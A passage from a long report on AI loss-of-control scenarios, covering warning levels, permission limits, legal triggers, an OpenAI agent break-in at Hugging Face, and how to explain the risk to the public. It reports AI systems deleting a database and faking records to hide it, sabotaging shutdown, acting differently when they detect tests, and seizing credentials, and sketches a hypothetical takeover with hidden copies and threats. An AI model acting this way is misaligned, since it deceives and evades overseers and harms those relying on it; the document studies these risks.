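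The argument about endpoints is therefore valid, but it only works if almost all paths lead to disaster, and more stories would not establish that. Yudkowsky and Soares think ten or a hundred might be more convincing, but if they wrote them all, the stories would show what the two of them expect, just as Critch's variants of the Production Web show what he expects. The forecast that a beginner will lose to a grandmaster is reliable because people have seen grandmasters play thousands of beginners, whereas nobody has seen a contest between people and a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case depends on the book's general arguments, not on the details of the plot.

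### Writing a scenario to test a plan

They also challenge unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is useful even to readers who disagree with that judgement, because a hopeful claim such as "people will switch it off if it causes trouble" can be as vague as a warning.

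AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that a policy's supporters test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. They repeatedly ask what happens next, and they check whether everyone in the story is doing what best serves their own interests. Two countries that were racing to build powerful AI would probably look for ways to cheat on an agreement to stop, so a story in which both simply comply needs to explain why.

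The group found such a problem while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that the other side had paused, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added an urgent programme to develop it. This changed their view of what governments should do now, because a country that starts developing the technology only when treaty negotiations begin may not have it in time.

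The method works on a smaller scale too. Suppose the invented hospital chain has bought everything through an AI agent for five years, and its emergency plan is to switch the agent off. A manager switches it off at nine in the morning. At ten, a ward asks for insulin, and nobody on the staff knows how to order it or whom to phone. Describing that one hour shows that the hospitals need to keep some trained buyers and a supplier who will answer the phone, which is easy to miss when the plan is a single sentence.

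One reader objected to assuming that political leaders follow their countries' interests, since they often act out of pride or on a whim. The group accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, but wants writers to state the reason whenever someone doesn't. It also acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A story has to choose one path, and writing that the government nationalises the AI companies "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so readers cannot see which parts the writers are sure of. Writers may also become more confident in their views while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks its biggest risk is relying too much on one scenario, so it writes several with different starting points.

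A plausible story also doesn't show that a policy is good. The group compares such a story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client would be foolish to hire a firm without a blueprint, but having one doesn't mean the firm should get the contract.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully show that an outcome is feasible but were a poor way to judge its probability, and the same limit applies to stories about losing control of AI. If every step in a story follows from the one before, the story disproves the claim that such a thing could never happen. Critch's original version leaves out who guards the factories, so it is missing a step and does not disprove that claim. Even a careful description of a step is not evidence that it is likely. The committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*, for example, does not show how a real committee would vote. To find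 out how likely the steps are, people need evidence from outside the story, such as how often AI agents hide what they have done, or how often companies stop a profitable system when they see signs of danger.

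## Can warning levels or legal triggers replace a single turning point?

Several groups want people to agree on a warning sign that would appear before control is lost, and to act on it even if they cannot see the turning point itself. Dam engineers do something similar. They don't know exactly how high the water must rise before the wall gives way, so they open the gates at a mark well below any height that worries them. The proposals differ mainly in whether people would monitor the AI systems or the people and companies that run them.

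### Seven warning signs

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a warning system based on Cold War intelligence work. Analysts then could not know an enemy's intentions, so they listed what it would have to do before attacking, such as moving troops, and watched for those steps. The institute uses "indicator" for a behaviour worth watching for and "indication" for documented evidence of that behaviour.

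It lists seven indicators for AI. Scheming means secretly pursuing misaligned aims while appearing cooperative. Deception means systematically giving people false beliefs, and manipulation includes finding and exploiting people who are easy to influence. Self-preservation means resisting shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access or human help that nobody granted. Goal misgeneralisation means that the system learned the wrong goal in training, like the agent that ignored the coin. Drift means that the system becomes less aligned during use, for example because users give high ratings to persuasive answers.

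The warning level depends on where these indications appear, how often, and in what combination.

| Level | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications, even in research |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several studies pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, two or more indicators together, or rare behaviour becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
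| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Control mechanisms that no longer work, failed corrections and harm on a large scale |

The levels are hard to apply consistently. One of the institute's own examples is an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite orders not to change anything. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute counts this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident in real use, it belongs at Level 2. But it also combined three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, which all appear under Level 4. The institute does not make clear whether Level 4 requires everything on its list or only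 some of it, so two careful analysts could place the same event two levels apart.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is even harder to assign to a level. OpenAI's agents were taking a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into another company's working servers. The institute takes no position on the current level. It also warns that systems may already be in wide use by the time Level 4 is reached, and that they may act too fast for people to respond.

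The scale also includes a line beyond which people could return systems to a safe state only by destructive measures. This brings back the turning point that the levels were supposed to replace. Analysts cannot tell from incident counts whether a correction that nobody has tried would still work.

### Watching what a company allows

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), the Apollo Research team that proposed the three degrees of loss of control, would start with what companies let AI systems do, because they see no agreement on which capabilities are dangerous or at what level. Developers also measure different things. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind had one for models that had substantially sped up AI development.

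A company can act on three other factors without settling this. The deployment context is the setting the system works in and the job it does, such as buying drugs for hospitals. Affordances are what the system can use to affect the world, such as a connection to the payment system. Permissions determine how it may use them, such as paying up to $5,000 without a signature.

Suppose the invented hospital chain first lets its purchasing agent read stock records and draft orders. If the agent fails, a buyer gets a bad draft. The chain then lets it send orders of up to $5,000 without approval, and it soon sends 40 a day. It could now misspend up to $200,000 a day, or $4.2 million in the three weeks before an auditor notices. A cap of $50,000 a week on orders that no person has approved would reduce that to $150,000. The managers can work out both totals without knowing the agent's aims, and the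 weekly cap still works if the agent splits a large order into smaller ones.

Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether a system needs each permission for its job. In their example, an email assistant doesn't need permission to delete messages, because archiving them keeps the inbox just as tidy. The purchasing agent needs to compare suppliers, but it doesn't need to edit the list of approved suppliers or the log that the auditor reads. A persuasive agent that can ask its manager for more permissions may get them one at a time, so someone other than the manager should review all of its permissions together. They should repeat the review whenever the chain installs a more capable model, even if the permissions stay the same.

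Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken as competition rewards companies for trusting AI with more. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something else goes wrong, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. In one example of a malfunction, some older OpenAI models were asked about a rare string of letters and explained the word "distribute" instead.

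The hospital chain would come closer to such a state as its agent began signing contracts and its purchasing staff left. A faulty software update could then stop the supply of insulin, and nobody would be able to order it by hand. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for dangers much larger than trouble at one company. But if most hospitals in a country used the same agent with the same permissions, one faulty update could stop orders at all of them.

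They argue that once society is in this state, every deployment carries some chance of losing control, and that society would probably lose it sooner or later. The timing depends heavily on the yearly chance. At 2% a year, the cumulative chance takes about 34 years to reach 50%, but at 0.2% a year it takes almost 350. Better safeguards could also lower the yearly chance, so their argument is a weak basis for predicting what will happen this century.

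Society could also enter the state of vulnerability without anyone noticing, because that state depends partly on capabilities that Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares's ordinary Tuesday has the same problem. The list of permissions is a more useful warning because a manager can read it today and see what has changed since last year.

### Hostile, accidental and slow losses

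*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* concentrates on what to do after AI systems get out of control and leaves detection to other work. But the properties it uses to sort incidents suggest what people would need to measure beforehand.

In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. The danger depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it is embedded in critical infrastructure. A capable system that has just escaped its developer may still depend on a few identifiable computers, which would give people a short time to cut it off. To do that, they would need to know where copies of the system are running and what each can access.

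An incident can happen by accident, without any hostile system. For example, trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market of money before anyone can intervene. For this kind of incident, people would measure how fast the systems act and how directly a failure in one causes failures in others.

The paper recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. One could pause all of the hospital chain's orders when a day's spending reaches three times the usual amount. A hostile system might learn where the limit is and stay just below it, so adversarial incidents require increasingly severe measures that stay in place until people verify that the danger is over.

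The paper also classes "slow capture", a passive loss of control that develops over years, as accidental. Circuit breakers suit it poorly because nothing happens fast enough to trip them. The paper uses them on the grounds that accidental dynamics stop when people break the connections between systems. That is true of a market crash, but disconnecting the agent at a hospital that no longer has purchasing staff would cause an emergency. For slow capture, the useful measurements are how many people can still do the work and how often anyone overrules the system.

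### Checking the supervisors

Engineers in fields where failures can kill people often look for danger in the whole system of people and machines. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply one of these methods to AI. Like Chin and colleagues, they treat control as a loop, and stress that the controller relies on a mental picture of the process. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the loop as a whole fails to keep the process within safe limits.

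Analysts using the method look for ways each command could go wrong. The controller might fail to give it when needed, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. OpenAI's staff made three of these mistakes with the command to stop their tests. They did not give it after the alert on 27 June. They took the shared software store offline on 5 July, nine days after agents had gained administrator rights over it. They restarted the tests two days later, before they understood what had happened. Their mental picture was also out of date, because the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board.

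Under this approach, a company would measure its own conduct, such as how long its staff take to stop a system after an alert and whether they update their understanding of the system when the model changes. Barrett and colleagues also warn that people relax safeguards after a period without incidents, even though that may have been luck. Regular audits and reviews of each change can reveal weakened safeguards before an accident, and a company that has neither should treat their absence as a warning.

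Barrett and colleagues analyzed only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains AI. They left out interactions among AI agents, which were central to the July incident, and left open whether the method would work for superintelligent systems. Even so, the method identifies the human errors of June and July more precisely than the warning levels do.

### What the legal texts count

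Laws need a more definite trigger than a warning scale does, because they can require a company to report an incident or shut down a system. Four legal texts from the United States and Europe set very different triggers.

| Legal text | What counts as loss of control | Status | Does the July 2026 incident fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | One kind of "critical safety incident" | Enacted in 2025 | Depends on how much harm is required |
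| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Published in 2025; voluntary | Depends on how one reads "or" |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Breaking rules or exceeding the intended scope, among other things | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Yes, from the first attempts in May |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A risky action that the developer did not intend | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 | Probably, from May |

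Stix and colleagues describe the California law as requiring developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents. Using the term "loss of control" in a law does not settle how severe an event must be to count. A law that required deaths or injuries, for example, would not cover a break-in in which two companies lost data and had to make repairs.

The EU code's definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, has a different problem, because it doesn't make clear whether people must lose all three abilities or just one. During the attack, OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents but could have shut them down at any time, so the incident fits the definition only if losing any one ability is enough. The definition also does not require the loss to be permanent.

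Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty applies only once a company has placed a model on the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, so the duty may not apply to it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, so European officials may have a narrower basis for acting. The gap matters beyond this case because *AI 2027*, the Sable story and Clymer's story all begin with an unreleased model.

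The Risk Evaluation Act has the broadest wording. It would cover the agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May, but also Claudius, Anthropic's AI shop manager, when it offered an employee a job it had no authority to offer. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such events are, and a broad definition can help by including minor cases. The same wording would be unworkable in a law that ordered a shutdown after every such event.

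The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House as H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order this for a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action by a model that the developer did not intend. The bill would apply to AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year, according to a news report posted by the Office of Ted Lieu (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

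If the Kill Switch Act had already been law, the agents' forbidden internet access in May would probably have met its definition, and OpenAI is large enough for the bill to apply. But Homeland Security could not have ordered a stop without knowing about the problem, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Officials could have acted earlier only if OpenAI had reported the signs from May and June, which its staff had not considered serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI also had the power to shut the agents down itself. The bill would be more useful in a case like *AI 2027*, where a company understands the danger and decides to continue.

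### Alarms that don't lead to action

OpenAI had warnings, so more indicators alone would not have helped. Its agents also put those warnings at risk. According to The Next Web, they read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

Ignoring an alarm isn't always careless. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each agent once every 1,000 days on average. A company that runs 10,000 agents gets ten false alarms a day, and the staff who investigate them will soon expect the next one to be false. The company could adjust the monitor to cut false alarms to one every ten days, but it might then miss more real trouble. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* generally advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electricity, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

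Actions that cause little disruption and can be reversed are much better suited to automatic triggers. A company could decide in advance to stop any agent as soon as it reaches the internet without permission, and to bar the team running the test from restarting it alone. The people on call would then not have to weigh a vague danger against a lost day of work. The Institute for Security and Technology wants its levels to prompt stronger responses, but it leaves the practical measures to later publications. Until someone attaches actions to the levels, the world could move from Level 2 to Level 3 without anyone being required to act.

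Tests are also unreliable warnings because they can overstate or understate the risk. In one set of experiments that the institute describes, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced such sabotage but did not end it for some models, so unclear instructions may explain part of the original result. But OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, so a low rate in a test may only show that the model recognised the test.

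This is a serious problem for a scale that puts trouble in the laboratory at Level 1 and trouble in real use at Level 2, because a system that behaves well only in tests would skip Level 1. The institute's advisers therefore recommend monitoring systems continuously after release. That would help, although a system that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise when it is being monitored.

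### Handovers that set off no alarm

The hospital agent that never breaks a rule would pass almost all of these checks. It deceives nobody, resists no shutdown and takes nothing without permission, so it shows none of the behaviour the seven indicators describe. It does only what its developer intended, so it does not meet the Kill Switch Act's definition. Under the EU code, the hospitals can still technically shut it down. A review of permissions would catch some of the change, but the hospitals' dependence can grow while the permissions stay the same, for example when the last trained buyer retires.

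An alarm for this kind of loss has to measure how well people can still do the work without the AI system. Hospitals could rehearse shutting the system down, as the hypothetical firm did. Health regulators could also require each hospital to report how long it would take to return to manual purchasing, as they might ask about emergency generators.

Even good figures from every hospital would not show whether the whole country could return to manual buying. A hundred hospitals might each report that they could do so within five weeks, because each plans to rehire the same few retired buyers. That plan could work for one hospital, but not for all of them at once.

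## How can such a scenario be explained to non-specialists?

Shutdown rehearsals and limits on AI agents cost money, and most of the managers, legislators and voters who would have to support them have never read a takeover scenario. When people first hear that an AI system could get beyond human control, they tend to ask why nobody would switch it off, why a computer program would want power, and how it could affect the physical world.

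### Answering the obvious questions

The most convincing answers to "Why not just turn it off?" come from the early parts of the scenario, before any AI system resists. People may not know that anything is wrong, as happened at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face in July. They may know about a problem but find stopping the system too disruptive, like a hospital where nobody remembers how to order insulin. Or they may disagree about the danger, as the committee in *AI 2027* does. The system itself prevents a shutdown only near the end, for example by running copies on computers that nobody can find.

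An explanation that goes straight to an AI acting beyond human control is easier to dismiss. In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, a short article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Eisenpress (2024) writes that a slightly more advanced AI could recruit human allies or threaten people with cyberattacks and bioterrorism. A sceptic will ask why nobody switched it off before it could do that. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes a problem that arises earlier. In one of the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), society has come to rely on a very advanced system, and GO-Science asks how people could then pause it to deal with a safety concern.

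Eisenpress points out that an AI system needs no feelings to seek power. A company might tell it to increase sales, and almost any such goal is easier to reach with more money and authority. The agents in July behaved somewhat like this when they collected passwords and administrator rights to help them pass a test. But this explains only why a system would break rules during a task. Researchers disagree about whether it would go on to seek lasting power, and a speaker should admit this disagreement.

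An AI system could harm people without hating them, though some people assume hatred would be necessary. Eisenpress illustrates this with the Tecopa pupfish, which died out because people wanted its hot spring for a resort and gave the fish no thought. The comparison makes indifference easy to understand, but it presupposes that AI systems would have as much power over people as people had over the fish.

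The simplest explanation of how an AI system could affect the physical world is that it can pay people to do things. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, hired staff and had a corporate card. Later in the scenario, people themselves connect AI systems to robots and weapons. Films usually skip the stage in which AI systems act by paying people. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about the future of AI, notes that stories tend to give AI a body because this makes them easier to follow. Someone who expects a robot may see no danger in a system with an email account and a budget.

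Other doubts come out only in conversation. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a British parliamentarian who was sure a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, suggests asking such people whether boards always prevent harm. A speaker could then explain that a board might hesitate if, for example, a competitor is close behind.

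### Retelling the story of Sable

AI in Context had 40 minutes to retell the Sable story and cover the main arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It published a list of eight of the main changes it made to the story and explained each one. It made seven of them at least partly for simplicity, and six at least partly for similarity to current AI systems.

Some of the cuts barely weaken the argument. Viewers can understand how people lose control without knowing that, in the book, the pandemic comes in several waves, or that Sable interferes with a smaller version of itself that its developer is making and builds a specialised model for biomedicine.

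The video also changes how Sable influences its own training, which affects what viewers might conclude about prevention. In the book, Sable's developer is going to train it further on its answers to mathematics problems, so Sable deliberately fills its reasoning with thoughts to pass on to later copies. In the video, it retrains itself directly. That is easier to picture, but it also makes prevention look easier, because a company could deny a model access to its own file. It would be much harder to stop a model from influencing its training through the work it is supposed to do.

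AI in Context published the list, so viewers can check for such differences. The list shows only what the makers intended. To find out what viewers understood, the makers could ask them to retell the story and say why the company failed to stop Sable.

### Other ways to present the danger

Eisenpress begins with a real event, the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push the price of some prominent shares down to a cent and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market before people could react. Eisenpress then imagines companies that have to adopt AI managers or lose to competitors that do, and political parties that need AI to win elections. This is roughly Critch's argument about competition, in an article that takes a few minutes to read.

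The crash is a good opening example because nobody on Wall Street wanted it. But the market recovered most of the loss that afternoon, so the crash shows that automated systems can act too fast for people to keep up, but not that people could lose control permanently. Eisenpress also compares a gradual AI takeover to how Hitler and Putin gained power through elections and then removed the limits on it. The second comparison makes a slow loss of power easy to imagine, but it can also lead readers to assume the AI has a dictator's ambition, which many sceptics doubt it would have.

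GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, mainly for government officials. The one closest to loss of control is "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a large company launches a system that can do almost any task and passes the agreed safety checks. Most people like what AI does for them, but some experts suspect that the new system could get around its safeguards. The scenario ends there, without a takeover. GO-Science left new government policies out of all five scenarios so that officials could test their own.

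A research company discussed the scenarios with 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two workshops. They seem to have been most openly afraid of the Knife Edge scenario, partly because they found even its benefits hard to picture. "There's a risk that it'd get smarter than you and can bypass security," one participant said. Participants disagreed about how plausible the scenario was. They preferred the scenario in which AI disappoints everyone, because society and jobs would still exist.

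The workshops had 32 participants, too few to represent a country, and GO-Science acknowledges that its focus on risks probably made the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. The workshops are more useful for finding out what confuses or worries people. For example, participants feared that people would lose the skills they would need if an AI system failed, and so reached one of the central ideas of gradual disempowerment without any theory.

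Avin thinks participatory exercises, including role-play, may be the most promising way to explore the future of AI, if they are realistic and draw on data and several fields. Novels have to entertain, and individual experts tend to predict badly. This conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies.

A role-play can convince people that competitive pressure is real in a way that an article can't. A minister who plays a chief executive with a competitor two months behind will feel the pressure to continue. But the designers decide how fast AI improves and what happens when players ignore a warning, so the outcome is weak evidence about what would really happen. A role-play also takes far more time than an article and reaches fewer people.

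*Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a simple workshop at Georgetown University. Participants considered how AI might contribute to growth, collapse, continuity or transformation by 2049, then wrote policies for the futures they had imagined. Lee believes this helped them think ahead, but gives no measurements. The format at least makes it difficult to treat one future as certain.

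### What audience research has found

Researchers have tested which messages people find compelling, which change their beliefs, and which make a danger feel close. A message could do all three without helping anyone understand how control could be lost.

Messages about human extinction ranked last of six themes in a survey by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Among people aged 18 to 24, human extinction ranked fourth.

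Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public through everyday concerns, so the result suits their strategy. Their method is sound for ranking messages, but even the message ranked last of 18 could be persuasive by itself. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

A later poll, published in October, gives a different impression. In it, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The July incident may have raised concern, but the two surveys also asked different questions. Respondents to the October poll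 could call both control and jobs very important, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose. Keeping AI under human control is also much easier to agree with than a message about extinction.

Some critics worry that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

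The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Immediate harms still worried people more. The best evidence that the headlines distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

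These are good experiments, and they make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines cause people to forget about present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi ran them in 2024, before agents did much ordinary work, and headlines are much shorter than a scenario. The experiments also measured individual opinions, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, stories about the distant future could still affect what institutions fund and what regulators pay attention to.

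The most relevant tests since July are in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, held focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. In late July, the script backed its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

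The summary gives no sample size and no figure for the effect. Between the rounds, Engagious also changed the script to call AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people stupid, and to acknowledge openly that the danger sounded like science fiction. The attack may well have made the difference, but the test cannot separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. In the first round, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for such rules may not need a takeover story.

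Personal stories can make a danger feel closer, according to *The As-If Machine* (2026). In two experiments, one on science funding (1,007 participants) and one on satellite cybersecurity (894), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers did.

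Feeling close to a risk did not always change people's views on policy. Compared with the expert's story, the stories moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. When the comparison group had written about something unrelated, the effect on science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither topic was loss of control, so the method might work better or worse for that subject.

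Stories can also help people think of more dangers. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured how evenly their answers were spread. Without a story, the spread was equivalent to about five equally common types. It rose to about eight with a story and 13 when people also discussed the story. This is a good reason to leave time for discussion, although people who can name more harms do not necessarily judge them better.

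Asking people whether a message has changed their minds provides much weaker evidence. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% said it made them more concerned. People can usually guess which answer the questioner hopes for, so a better test would compare participants' views with those of people who had read something else.

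### Explaining the danger to legislators

ControlAI's experience seems to contradict the finding that messages about extinction do badly. Its campaign statement in Britain quotes a 2023 warning by AI scientists and company heads about the risk of extinction. Several MPs and parliamentary staff predicted that nobody would sign the statement, but about a third of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed up to May 2025 did. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings.

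The two results are compatible. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, so the speaker can answer objections, while survey respondents see each message for a few seconds. The parliamentarians had also agreed to a meeting, which suggests some interest. ControlAI is reporting on its own campaign, without a comparison group. Signatures also became easier to get after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced colleagues. The figures show that the subject is not too strange for legislators, but not how well the signatories understood it.

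García Martínez opens with the 2023 warning and the names of its signatories, because a campaigner who only says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it immediately. This worked in Parliament, but similar appeals to authority failed with the American conservatives in July. Citing authorities may persuade people to listen, but it doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. Some parliamentarians also suspected company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replied that scientists with no such interest had given the same warning.

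One of ControlAI's most useful phrases is that AI is "grown, not built". Developers train a model on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The phrase helps listeners see why a company can't just find the faulty instruction and delete it. Concrete examples also help, because many people have seen only unimpressive uses of AI. One parliamentarian's staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes.

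After a parliamentarian interrupted one briefing to ask what one person could do about such a large problem, García Martínez began mentioning possible next steps much earlier. A real incident can supply these steps because, unlike the fictional Sable scenario, it involves a real company that people can question. After the Hugging Face attack, the American senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about what had happened and how the company had responded, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

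### Choosing a story

A single vivid story is easier to remember and repeat than several short ones, which matters to a legislator who has to explain the issue to voters. But listeners may take it for a prediction, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. GO-Science avoided this by using five scenarios, but participants had less time for each. A speaker could instead tell one story and stop once or twice to ask what else might happen. This would keep the story memorable and allow the kind of discussion that helped people in the healthcare study.

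The scenario that is easiest to explain may not be the one that poses the greatest risk. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that popular books had made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this did not make it the greatest risk. A slow handover of authority is harder to make interesting because it has no villain and no single dramatic event. A writer could follow one person through it, such as a hospital buyer whose job disappears and who later gets a desperate phone call.

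A familiar description can be accurate and still mislead. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious. In the institute's focus groups and interviews, this description reassured people who had thought AI might take over, and they began to see AI as something people could control. The description worked for the institute's purpose, which was to shift attention to bias and the people behind AI systems.

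It is a mistake to reassure people about loss of control by telling them that AI is not conscious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need consciousness to do it, just as a computer virus doesn't. FrameWorks Institute also collected its evidence between December 2022 and August 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Most people then knew AI mainly as chatbots. A speaker could say that AI is not conscious but can still pursue a goal, deceive people and ignore instructions.

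Real incidents are more persuasive than invented ones, and people can check them. But no real incident has gone as far as a takeover, so a speaker who relies on one may be tempted to exaggerate it. Engagious describes an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox'". Someone who hears only that phrase could think the model had got away for good, although it was still running on OpenAI's computers. An invented story can continue where the incident stopped, as long as the speaker says where the invention begins.

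Dates create a different problem. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and if 2027 ends without a crisis, many people will probably conclude that the danger was imaginary. Even though that would be poor reasoning, a legislator who had repeated the date would look foolish. It is hard to say how much trust the story would lose. But dates also create urgency and let people see when a forecast has failed.

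A scenario can also date an event too late. In GO-Science's Knife Edge scenario, evaluators in 2030 worry that an AI system behaves well because it recognises their tests. Real evaluators already had this problem by 2026. Rapid growth makes such errors likely, since something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Trippenbach and colleagues think *AI 2027* feels unrealistic partly because people have a poor sense of such growth. For a general audience, tying a story to conditions, such as "when hospitals can no longer buy supplies without AI", is usually safer than tying it to a year.

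### A worked example

Speakers can easily mix up what has happened with what they fear will happen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) includes the claim that human oversight is already eroding, and mentions models that deceived evaluators or changed code to avoid shutdown in research settings. Researchers have observed that behaviour, but whether it means oversight is eroding is a matter of interpretation. The account below therefore notes whether each step has been observed.

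| The account | Status |
|---|---|
| A hospital chain tells an AI assistant to keep its shelves full. The assistant writes to suppliers, compares prices and pays the bills. | Already observed, in small shops |
| Big orders need a manager's signature, which slows the assistant down. In training, fast work earned it a high score, so it splits big orders into small ones. | Plausible extension of rule-breaking in tests |
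| The shelves are full and the managers are pleased. They let it choose suppliers and sign contracts. Other hospitals do the same, and the people who used to do the buying leave. | Plausible extension |
| The company that makes the assistant uses the same kind of AI to write its own software and to watch for faults. | Already observed |
| Some copies learn that human checks keep stopping them from finishing their work. They start to hide what they do, and they train the next version to hide it too. | Assumption |
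| An engineer finds false records and wants to switch everything off. But hospitals, power stations and the army now rely on this AI, and nobody knows how long they could manage without it. The government decides to wait. | Plausible extension |
| Meanwhile, the hidden copies move to computers that the company doesn't control. They pay people to look after these computers, using stolen money. | Assumption |
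| When the government finally orders a shutdown, the hospitals lose their assistant, but the hidden copies keep running. They threaten to cut off the electricity if anyone comes after them, and nobody can find them all. | Assumption |

The story starts in a hospital because most people can picture one and a missed order there can hurt someone. It moves to the AI company in the fourth step because an AI system that writes its developer's software might have a way to train its successors, which a purchasing assistant has no obvious way to do. Leaving out that step would make the account less accurate, since it would suggest that an ordinary office program could take over a country by itself.

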